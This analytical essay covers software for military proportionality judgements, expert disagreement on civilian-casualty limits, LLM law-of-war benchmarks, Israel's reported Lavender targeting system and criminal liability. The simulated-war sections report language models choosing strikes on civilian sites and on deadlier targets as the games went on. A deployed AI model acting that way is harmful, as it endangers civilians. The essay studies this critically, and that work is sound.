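Arkin's program completes the weighing at the moment of attack. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) thinks that software without human-level understanding can't judge whether harm is excessive, and that it doesn't need to. The proportionality test has three parts, which different people can do at different times: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Zając would have software estimate the harm, because he considers predicting the effects of an explosion to be physics rather than ethics, and have people do the other two parts beforehand.

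This makes the harm estimate sound easier than it is. The effects of a blast can be calculated, but the number of people in a building is a guess, as it is in the US method. Zając also counts people who die because a strike cuts off power or water, and suggests loading the locations of essential sites into the weapon's memory. That would help the weapon avoid a waterworks, but not estimate how many people would die without one.

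Zając describes three ways to use autonomous weapons within these limits:

- Send them where there are no civilians. That covers almost all air combat, most naval combat and some deserts and jungles, and nobody has to weigh anything.
- Send them against a specific target, with a maximum level of harm that a commander has set for it. The limit needs an expiry time. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its value within an hour.
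- Put a "price tag" on a class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths a tank in a given sector is worth, and the weapon could attack any tank it found there if the estimate stayed within the limit.

The limit for a specific target resembles a casualty cut-off value, except that exceeding it stops the weapon. Zając also sees an advantage over human pilots, who may lower an estimate because they want the strike to go ahead.

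### A formula for every legal test

Other researchers have tried to write down the whole legal procedure. For the 2022 COINE workshop, which deals with norms and ethics in systems of AI agents, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, followed the steps by which NATO commanders choose targets and turned the legal tests into formulas. Each possible attack gets a score for incidental harm (IH) and a score for military advantage (MA). The main tests are:

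- Choice of target: if two attacks offer about the same MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
- Proportionality: an attack is lawful if IH ÷ MA ≤ p, where p is the threshold of excessiveness.
- Minimising harm: choose the attack with the lowest IH ÷ MA.

Minimising the ratio of IH to MA doesn't always minimise harm. Suppose a small bomb on a depot has an IH of 2 and an MA of 5, and a large bomb has an IH of 3 and an MA of 10. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, so the program must choose the large bomb. The law lets a commander consider how much advantage would be lost by using the small bomb, but it doesn't require anyone to kill more people for a better ratio.

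People would rate the results of many imagined attacks, and a machine-learning model would learn to predict their ratings and so produce the scores. Kwik and colleagues accept that this part may be opaque, but keep the legal tests as explicit rules so that others can inspect them. They did not build or test the system, though the same research group reported an experimental verification of a formal model in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022).

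In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, the journal version of a workshop paper, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) concede that the hard part is the scoring rather than the balancing. A mistake in the article also shows why explicit rules are useful. Its proportionality test replaces harm with civilian well-being (Civ), which falls as harm rises, and permits an attack if military advantage (MA) ≤ p × Civ. If p × Civ is 5, the test permits an attack with an advantage of 4 but rejects one that causes the same harm for an advantage of 6. This is backwards, and probably a slip, since the workshop version is correct. A reader can find the mistake in a minute because the rule is explicit, whereas it would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

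### Training a program on proportionality

The most recent of these proposals uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Maathuis (2026), in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, describes each attack by four features. Injuries, deaths and military advantage each have three levels, and damage to objects is either present or absent, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 situations. The program classifies one situation at a time as "proportional" or "disproportional" and receives +10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one.

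Maathuis compares two learning methods. SARSA keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimate of how good answer a is in state s, and updates it after every answer:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and answer. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The other method, PPO, stores a probability for each answer. It makes an answer more likely when the reward was better than expected, and limits how much one update can change those probabilities.

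Maathuis tested SARSA and PPO with two definitions of injury, one physical only and one that included psychological harm. SARSA's accuracy was about 44 per cent with the first and 41 per cent with the second, both below the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would average. PPO took longer to train but scored 100 per cent with both definitions. Maathuis therefore recommends PPO, but acknowledges that it may have overfitted, learning its training cases too closely to cope with others.

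A more basic reason to discount the perfect score is that the training software needs the correct answer for each of the 54 states before it can award +10 or −10. Those answers come from expert rules, so the proportionality judgement was complete before training began. Maathuis describes no separate test cases, and a printed list of the 54 answers would also score 100 per cent. The result is another lookup table like Arkin's, produced less directly. SARSA's failure is also poor evidence about proportionality. A table this small should be easy to learn, so the failure more likely came from how Maathuis trained the program.

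Machine learning could be useful if there were too many situations to list. Maathuis plans to use neural networks for finer measures of harm, and such a program would have to extend the experts' answers to cases they hadn't seen. Testing how well it does that would require new cases and independent judgements of them.

### The value of a target depends on the campaign

All these programs need a figure or category for military advantage, which a weapon at the scene can't work out. Zając gives the example of a tank blocking the road chosen for a major offensive. It is worth far more than an identical tank elsewhere, but it would lose that extra value if the general chose another road. Schieman counts "global reasoning" among the main difficulties for any machine that has to follow the laws of war.

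Zając replies that soldiers usually don't know the campaign plan either. A tank crew fires at an enemy tank because it is dangerous, or because destroying more tanks than you lose tends to win wars. Commanders who can set a target's value for a pilot can also set it for a machine. A machine that counts only the ordinary value of a tank will tend to undervalue its targets, and so hold back more than a person would. It may overvalue some targets, such as a tank its crew has abandoned, but people make that mistake too.

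This is a good reply for tanks and artillery, which are worth destroying on most days of a war. It is weaker for buildings, whose military use can end quickly. A price tag of two civilians per tank would also permit up to 100 deaths over fifty tanks, without anyone having judged that total. Zając quotes the Red Cross commentary on the treaty that a coordinated attack in many places can only be judged as a whole, but applies the point to large planned operations. Zając also mentions a proposal to adjust a target's value automatically as the enemy's losses mount, which would help if commanders also capped total civilian deaths.

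### Lives and advantage have no common unit

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when no common scale measures both. Civilian deaths and military advantage seem to be incommensurable, which is a problem for the ratio IH ÷ MA. Suppose an attack would kill four civilians and the raters score its advantage as 8 out of 10. The ratio is 0.5. If they had scored the same attack as 80 out of 100, the ratio would be 0.05. So p can't be interpreted without knowing the raters' scale, and no fact about the war determines the right scale or the right p. Arkin's table avoids the division by using categories. Zając objects that this only moves the problem, because officers who would have argued about what counts as "excessive" now argue about what counts as "low" or "medium".

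Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, denies that military advantage and civilian harm are so different. He treats proportionality as a utilitarian principle and proposes building algorithms from Jeremy Bentham's method for weighing pleasure against pain. But Bentham had a common unit, pleasure, and the objection is that commanders have no such unit for comparing military advantage with civilian harm.

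Zając argues more convincingly that people compare unlike things all the time and that some of these comparisons are easy. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is almost always excessive, while killing one civilian to do so usually isn't. If even these judgements were impossible, human commanders couldn't apply the proportionality rule either.

That seems right, but it leaves a wide gap between the clear cases. Zając accepts that reasonable answers can differ by a factor of ten or more. A single threshold hides that range, but a program could use two. It would allow attacks below the lower one, refuse those above the upper one, and refer the rest to a person, or hold fire if it couldn't reach anyone. Holding fire would fit the view of the legal scholar Adil Haque, who, Zając reports, argues that soldiers should refrain from any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. Arkin's governor,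 the workshop formulas and Maathuis's programs all give only a yes or a no.

### Who does the weighing

If the person who sets the weights makes the decision, the decision-makers here include whoever wrote Arkin's table, whoever picks p, the people who rate imagined attacks and the experts behind Maathuis's 54 answers. The officer who launches the weapon may have little left to decide. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, or HCSS (2025), warns that commanders who rely on decision-support systems may also lose the ability to judge proportionality themselves.

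Zając replies that rules written in advance by well-informed people are often better than intuition. Few people, for example, wanted each local doctor to decide who got the first COVID vaccines. Commanders under fire are also biased, and tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and value their troops above foreign civilians. Winter adds that writing the algorithms would give states, alone or together, a chance to adopt stricter standards than the law now requires.

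The comparison with vaccines supports writing rules in advance. But patients could read the order of priority and complain about it, whereas armies keep the numbers in their rules secret, as the United States does with its current method. It is also harder to hold anyone to account for the decisions of a model trained on thousands of ratings than for those of a committee with named members.

Zurek and colleagues argue that the commander stays legally responsible and must make sure the device performs any delegated test correctly. A commander could hardly do that without knowing whose ratings the model learned from and what the rating scale meant. Arkin's screens could show this information, along with the mission's harm limit, when that limit expires and the name of the person who set it. Both that person and the operator could then sign.

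## Whether experts and language models agree on what is proportionate

The design by Kwik and colleagues and Maathuis's programs both take their standard of proportionality from people. Such programs can copy human judgement only if the humans broadly agree. If two well-informed officers would answer very differently about the same attack, the program will learn the answer of whichever officer its developers asked, or an average that neither holds. Testing a language model on the law of war raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide which answers are right.

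### What officers and scholars answered

The main evidence on human agreement is an experiment by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), *Unreliable Protection*. They questioned 289 scholars of the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a report in Hebrew, describes the design in full.

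Each participant read two scenarios from the same invented war, in which one country has invaded another to annex part of it. In the first, the defenders can bomb the invaders' general headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In the second, they can bomb a fairly small air base, one of the invaders' three. Both targets are next to a densely populated area, and the chance to attack will probably be gone tomorrow. In both scenarios, there is no less deadly way to gain the same advantage, so participants only had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

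Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was then chose one of four answers: attack only if no civilians would die, attack at almost any cost in civilian lives, attack if no more than a number of civilians they specified would die, or "I can't give a reasoned answer". The experimenters also varied things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the scenarios. Before giving their own limit, some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 civilians.

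The scholars and officers seemed to understand the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, in which 331 legal experts judged targeted killings, also found that their judgements responded to relevant facts. But the limits that people filled in were far apart:

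| Maximum acceptable civilian deaths | Scholars | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, some of which were enormous. The officers' mean answer for the headquarters was 11,448, although their median was 50.

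Statman and colleagues measure disagreement by dividing the width of the middle half by the median, and treat 1 as the most that a reliable group should score. The scholars' figure for the headquarters is:

(500 − 50) ÷ 125 = 3.6

Splitting the experts by nationality helped, but no group met the standard. Scholars from outside the United States came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest from it, with 5.43 for the same target. Israeli officers also set lower limits than American officers, although both learn the same rule. The scholars' academic field and the officers' combat experience made no real difference.

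### What the experiment can show

Only 66 of the 289 scholars and 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for the headquarters, and these figures come from them. The others rejected the target, picked one of the extremes, or declined to name a figure. The experts probably disagree more than the table shows, because it leaves out everyone who would accept no deaths or almost any number.

Asking officers for the maximum number of deaths they would accept makes disagreement look worse than it would be in many actual decisions. A commander usually has an estimate of the deaths and must approve or refuse the strike. Three-quarters of the officers who gave a number for the headquarters would accept 30 deaths or more, so most of them would approve a strike that would kill 20 people. Three-quarters set their limit at 200 or lower, so most would refuse one that would kill 300. They would split over a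 strike that would kill 80. This favours a program with two thresholds over one with a single cut-off.

Answering a questionnaire also differs from making decisions in a war. Officers in a war have legal advisers, rules of engagement and much more information about the target, which might bring their answers closer together. They also have soldiers to protect, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman, in their closing remarks to the report, expect officers to be more permissive when force seems necessary to defend their own side. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

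The study by Statman and colleagues offers a little evidence on Dorsey's worry that cut-off values anchor commanders' judgement. Reading the figure of 30 hardly changed the officers' answers. Statman and colleagues report that it influenced scholars and the public. The estimates suggest that it lowered their limits, but they are too imprecise to rule out chance. The officers' result is only weak evidence against anchoring, because a number in a questionnaire carries much less authority than one in a commander's orders.

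### Language models know the rule

Armies have started to buy language models for planning. One US project, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operational plans and test them in simulated wargames. The simplest way to check such models is to ask them what the law says. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4 per cent.

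One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage, and asks what mainly constrains it. The correct option restates the rules on excessive harm and feasible precautions. A model can choose this option without judging whether 15 deaths are too many. Officers and scholars would presumably also choose it and still disagree about whether 15 deaths are too many. Johns and colleagues found that the models were weaker where they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty, and they caution that high scores don't show readiness for autonomous use.

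### How models behaved in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied what models do rather than what they know. It simulated an air war between six invented countries, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 playing all six. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

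Two of the measures count strikes. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian sites, such as hospitals. The law forbids these strikes outright. The dual-use target rate is the same average for sites with both civilian and military functions, such as bridges and power stations, where a strike may be lawful. The other two measure how deadly the strikes are, using a figure that Drinkall adapted from the casualty cut-off value.

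Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target a fixed score in expected deaths, equal to the average death toll of three real attacks on similar sites. A bridge scores 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. One measure averages these scores across a model's strikes, and the other takes the highest score in each simulation. The scores have the same unit as a cut-off value, but no score in the simulation stops a strike or sends it up the chain of command.

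| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average deaths score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama 3.1 was the most dangerous on nearly every measure, although its lead in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. All three models chose deadlier targets as the war went on. The region made much less difference than the model did. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

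The comparison between models is the most useful result because they all faced the same situation. The absolute figures are less informative because there is no human baseline and half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. Six countries took three actions each per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices per simulation, and even Llama 3.1 attacked civilian sites in only about 1.4 per cent of them. One model played every country, so an aggressive model also faced aggressive opponents, which could have magnified small differences between models.

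The benchmark also depends on Drinkall's own classifications. It counts a commercial airport as civilian and a railway station as dual-use, so only bombing the airport crosses a "red line". It has no deaths score for strikes on purely military targets. The headquarters and the air base from the human experiment would both be in that group, although the proportionality rule is mainly for attacks like those. Drinkall's results are therefore better evidence of whether models respect the ban on attacking civilians than of how they weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

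### A test of newer models

Newer models have since replaced the three that Drinkall tested. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. In each scenario, the model acts as the commander and drafts a plan. The compliance score is the share of applicable legal limits that the plans respected.

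Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three small ones that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5. Compressing the small models to make them faster reduced their scores further, in one case to 7.5 per cent. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total, and the best models' mistakes tended to be in subtle cases of it.

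In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed parts of the scenarios, and the models often didn't become more cautious or ask for more information. Real commanders often lack details about nearby civilians. When those details were removed but the troop numbers remained, the models tended to just compare the troop numbers.

The compliance scores are based on checklists that three experts in military law wrote, one for each legal principle. The proportionality checklist compares expected advantage with expected harm on the basis of precedents. Because there is so little case law, the experts presumably had to supply much of the standard themselves. Three language models then scored the plans against the checklists. All three were also among the nine models being tested, so they scored their own plans as well as the other models'.

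Li and colleagues tested this method on 27 scenarios that human experts had also judged. Models with the checklist matched the human consensus 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent when they relied on their own legal judgement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a written standard makes models agree more often with the experts who support it. It doesn't show that other experts would have written the same standard, and the human experiment gives good reason to doubt that they would.

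### Should software have a common standard?

The experts' disagreement arguably makes a common standard more urgent. If officers' limits for the same headquarters range from 30 to 200 and beyond, the safety of the people living nearby depends on who is on duty. With a shared limit, officers would treat those people alike, and a government could publish and defend the number. Laws often set a fixed number for similar reasons. No fact about human beings makes 18 the correct voting age, but a fixed age is better than letting each polling clerk decide who is mature enough.

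One view is that there is no correct number to encode. In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the number as a coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths, and says that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". Averaging the answers wouldn't find it either, because the median depends on whom you ask. A program based on American officers' answers would have a more permissive standard than one based on Israeli officers' answers.

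The better response depends on why the experts disagree. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replied to the report, suggests three causes: the rule is vague, people have conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and they had different ideas of how much the attack would achieve. A clearer rule would help with the first and better information with the third. Setting a common number would settle the moral disagreement only by imposing one side's view. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the scenarios described the military advantage in words and left participants to imagine how large it was.

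Kremnitzer proposes expressing military advantage as lives saved, on both sides, so that commanders compare lives with lives. This would supply the common unit that Arkin's and Kwik's programs lack. Much of the difficulty would then lie in forecasting, and the scenarios state that nobody can predict with certainty how many lives destroying the headquarters would save. In Kremnitzer's other test, which is easier to use, commanders ask what toll among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy made a similar attack for a similar gain.

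A common standard is therefore still defensible if it is openly a choice and someone with the authority to make that choice answers for it. The case is much weaker if developers present the number as something they learned from experts. The number would also have to change with the value of the target, unlike a voting age. In the follow-up article *In Bello Proportionality*, De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan turn from numbers to virtue ethics, which judges people by their character rather than by a formula. This may help in training officers, but it gives programmers little they can put into code.

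Amichai Cohen, another law professor who replied to the report, thinks armies should concentrate on procedure. Cohen reads "excessive" as deliberately vague and thinks civilians are protected mostly by duties that people can check, such as gathering intelligence, warning residents and investigating afterwards. Cohen notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. Software could help with these duties without any exchange rate, for example by blocking a strike request until someone has recorded what they know about the people nearby and which smaller weapons they considered. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman also rely on the duty to avoid unnecessary harm, but they want researchers to test whether officers apply it correctly. Their own experiment couldn't test this because its scenarios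 ruled out any less harmful attack.

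## Lavender and civilian-casualty limits in Gaza

Israel's bombing of Gaza in late 2023 is the most widely reported case of an army combining target-finding software with fixed limits on civilian deaths. The war began on 7 October, when Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Within hours the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) loosened its rules on air strikes, a change it acknowledges. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists anonymously that the army also used a program called Lavender to choose whom to bomb, with little human checking. The IDF denies this.

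### What the two systems do

Lavender rates people, while another program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings to bomb. According to *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, the IDF's spokesperson announced in November 2023 that the Gospel was helping to produce targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already told an Israeli news site that an AI-based system produced 100 new targets a day during fighting in 2021, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year. The claim that people barely checked these targets comes from an anonymous former officer.

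Most of what the public knows about how Lavender scored people comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), which relied on six anonymous intelligence officers. By their account, developers fed the program data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned what those people had in common and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, they said, the program marked 37,000 people, most of them junior. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb him there.

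Christopher Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls this technique supervised classification. People decide what a Hamas member looks like in the data, and the program finds others who fit that description. If the attributes are as broad as being male, of fighting age and connected to some part of Hamas's administration, a match does little to show whether the law allows an attack on that person.

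In a published reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its analysts must independently verify every target.

A 2023 lecture is hard to reconcile with part of that denial. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, in which "Col. Yoav", the head of the AI centre at Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had used the system in 2021. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

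The IDF's description of Lavender as a "database" has some independent support. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But three officers said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units, which could explain why witnesses disagree. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can settle the matter without access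 to the IDF's systems.

### Twenty seconds and a 10 per cent error rate

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that Lavender began as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90 per cent were correct. The army then told officers to treat its results much like an order, without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, officers only had to check that the target was a man, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. A senior officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each check and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

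Checking that the voice on the phone was male could not catch the mistake that B. considered most common. A militant would give his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the air force would bomb that man at home with his family.

The 90 per cent figure is also ambiguous. +972 Magazine describes it in one place as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and in another as the share of targets who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also employed police officers and civil defence workers, who are normally civilians. A source who worked with Lavender's data team said that its training data included civil defence workers, which would have made the program more likely to mark people like them.

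An error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. B. said that on days with too few targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above 80 and 90 per cent of them are militants. Another 10,000 score between 70 and 80, and 60 per cent of those are militants. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 raises the number of wrongly marked people from 2,000 to 6,000, and the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent. The program has not changed, but an officer has widened the definition of a militant because the air force wanted more targets. The earlier check of several hundred cases would not reveal the higher error rate.

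### Limits by rank

The reported limits on civilian deaths changed with time and with the target's rank:

| Period | Target | Civilians per strike | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Most targets | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Any militant, including the lowest ranks | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| First weeks of the war | Junior militants marked by Lavender | Up to 15 or 20, and 5 for a time | +972 Magazine |
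| From 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Up to 10 without special permission | Kingsley |
| A few occasions | Senior commanders | More than 100 | Both |

The limit of 20 from 7 October is the best-supported figure, because the New York Times team verified the military's orders with officers who knew their content. The figures for Lavender's targets come from the memories of a few anonymous officers. One remembered 15 and another 20, and only B. described the temporary drop to five.

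Like a US casualty cut-off value, a limit of 20 civilian casualties may determine only who can approve a strike, leaving that officer to judge whether the harm is excessive. The IDF describes its procedure this way, saying that officers assess the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, and never by category. But an officer identified as A., who served in a target operations room, told +972 Magazine that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission even if 20 civilians would be killed, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

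If A. is right, the limit replaced the judgement of whether each strike was proportionate. Whoever set it had decided that killing any junior militant justified up to 20 civilian deaths, regardless of what he was doing or how much military advantage his death would bring. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) quotes Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who says that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others, so an army can't set one tolerable number for a category of targets. If the IDF is right, officers still judged proportionality for each strike under the limit. The order's existence doesn't settle which account is right, but records of individual strikes might, if they showed officers rejecting attacks with 8 or 12 expected civilian deaths because the target wasn't important enough.

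Three of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army also chose weapons by rank, using only unguided bombs against Lavender's junior targets to save expensive bombs for more important people. This reverses the principle of proportionality, which permits less civilian harm when the target is less important. The IDF replied that it chooses weapons on operational and humanitarian grounds and that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

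Any limit also depends on the estimate that officers compare with it. Kingsley reported that they often used a crude model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with levels before the war, which gave the share of residents who had stayed. Officers then assumed that any given building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 10 per cent of a sector's residents seemed to remain, a house with 16 people before the war would count as holding one or two:

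16 × 0.10 = 1.6

In November 2023 Israel bombed a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering there, and at least 42 died. Kingsley says the occupancy model would have estimated that only a handful of people were there. It couldn't account for relatives moving in together, and it counted people without power or a signal as gone. The IDF said it was attacking a tunnel.

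### Small errors over thousands of strikes

Imagine a campaign of 5,000 strikes on suspected junior militants at home. The limit is 10 civilians per strike, but the average strike kills only 3 as well as its target. The software picks the right man 95 per cent of the time, which halves the error rate that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender. Then:

- Men wrongly marked as militants: 5,000 × 0.05 = 250
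- Other people killed: 5,000 × 3 = 15,000
- Civilians killed altogether: 15,250
- Militants killed: 4,750

Every strike is well inside the limit, which would have allowed 50,000 deaths across all the strikes. In the 250 mistaken strikes, 750 people die beside men who were not militants, for no military advantage. An officer reviewing a single strike would notice none of this, because the officer would see only a probable militant and three expected deaths.

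The IDF briefly limited the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. Kingsley reported that an order of 8 October 2023 set the limit at 500 a day, and that the high command removed it two days later. Military officials described the limit as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, the US military academy, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to reach.

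Israel has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out the proportionality rule, but the IDF says it follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Those rules apply to each attack, so a good average over thousands of strikes can't satisfy them. Before every strike, officers have to do what is feasible to verify that the target is a militant and to spare the people around him, for example by waiting until he leaves home. They must then weigh the remaining civilian harm against the expected military advantage.

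One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the short checks by saying there is no time in a war to build a case against every target. Time does limit how much checking is feasible. 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to spend an hour on each of 37,000 people. A senior officer told the New York Times that Israel's leaders believed the country faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon. That is a serious argument for haste in the first days, but a much weaker one for bombing a low-ranking man asleep at home some weeks later, when the army could have checked him first and lost little by the delay.

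### Who could be criminally liable

If an army neglects these duties, it breaks the law of war, but to convict a person, prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to do the act, and must have known the relevant facts or known that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness is a lower standard, which covers a person who sees a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Scharf and Bazzy note that it is typically not enough for international crimes. The four most obvious defendants are in very different positions:

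- The operator who spends 20 seconds on a target believes that he is probably a militant. That is a mistake about the facts, not an intention to kill a civilian. An operator who knows that the check can't catch errors might be reckless, but was following instructions that others wrote.
- The approving officer has an estimate of civilian deaths to hand. This makes a case about proportionality easier to prove than one about mistaken identity, but the prosecution must show that the officer knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The officer can answer that headquarters had authorised it.
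- The senior commander who approved the use of Lavender or set the limit of 20 had the most control over the results. Prosecutors could try to show that this person ordered attacks knowing that many would be clearly excessive.
- The developer chose the training data and may have known its faults, but may not have known how officers would use the ratings, or at what threshold.

Prosecutors can also charge senior officers under the doctrine of command responsibility. Military superiors are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than intent. However, the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it would not apply if every operator made an honest mistake.

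### Digital subordinates and co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close this gap by adapting existing doctrines. A commander would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate", with duties towards it like those towards soldiers. The commander would have to test it before use, monitor it, stop it when it goes wrong, and look for its faults instead of trusting assurances. Since punishing software is pointless, any punishment would go to the people responsible. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because each controls part of what the system does.

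These duties would have mattered in the case of Lavender, since checking several hundred targets once and then changing the threshold would be poor supervision of a human unit too. But calling the program a subordinate doesn't supply the crime that command responsibility requires, because a program can't form criminal intent. Extending the doctrine to developers is harder still, because command responsibility depends on the power to prevent or punish crimes, and an engineer usually can't call off a strike.

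The second idea is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict the people behind it as accessories. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014. Katanga supplied weapons for others' attack on the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy argue that somebody who knowingly deploys a system with foreseeable risks makes a similar contribution. They prefer this to strict liability, which would require no proof of fault, because the ICC's statute requires a guilty mind and states are unlikely to agree on a new treaty.

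The comparison is only partly convincing. Katanga knowingly helped people who intended to commit crimes, and he was convicted under a provision that covers contributions to a group with a common purpose. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent, so if everyone in the chain honestly believed that they were attacking militants lawfully, there is no criminal group to assist. The argument works better where commanders knew that strikes would be clearly excessive. An engineer who learned this and kept the system running would be in something like Katanga's position, even if the software were not considered a co-perpetrator. Relaxing the mental element for AI would also raise a problem of fair warning, because it would come close to extending the definition of a crime by analogy, which the ICC's statute prohibits.

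### Is the gap any larger than before?

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, doubts that machines create a special accountability problem. Heller's 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* is about weapons that select targets themselves, but its argument also applies to Lavender. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Neither does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Because the law already leaves such deaths unpunished, machines would make accountability worse only if they caused more of them. Heller expects machines to identify targets more accurately than people do, which would mean fewer such deaths.

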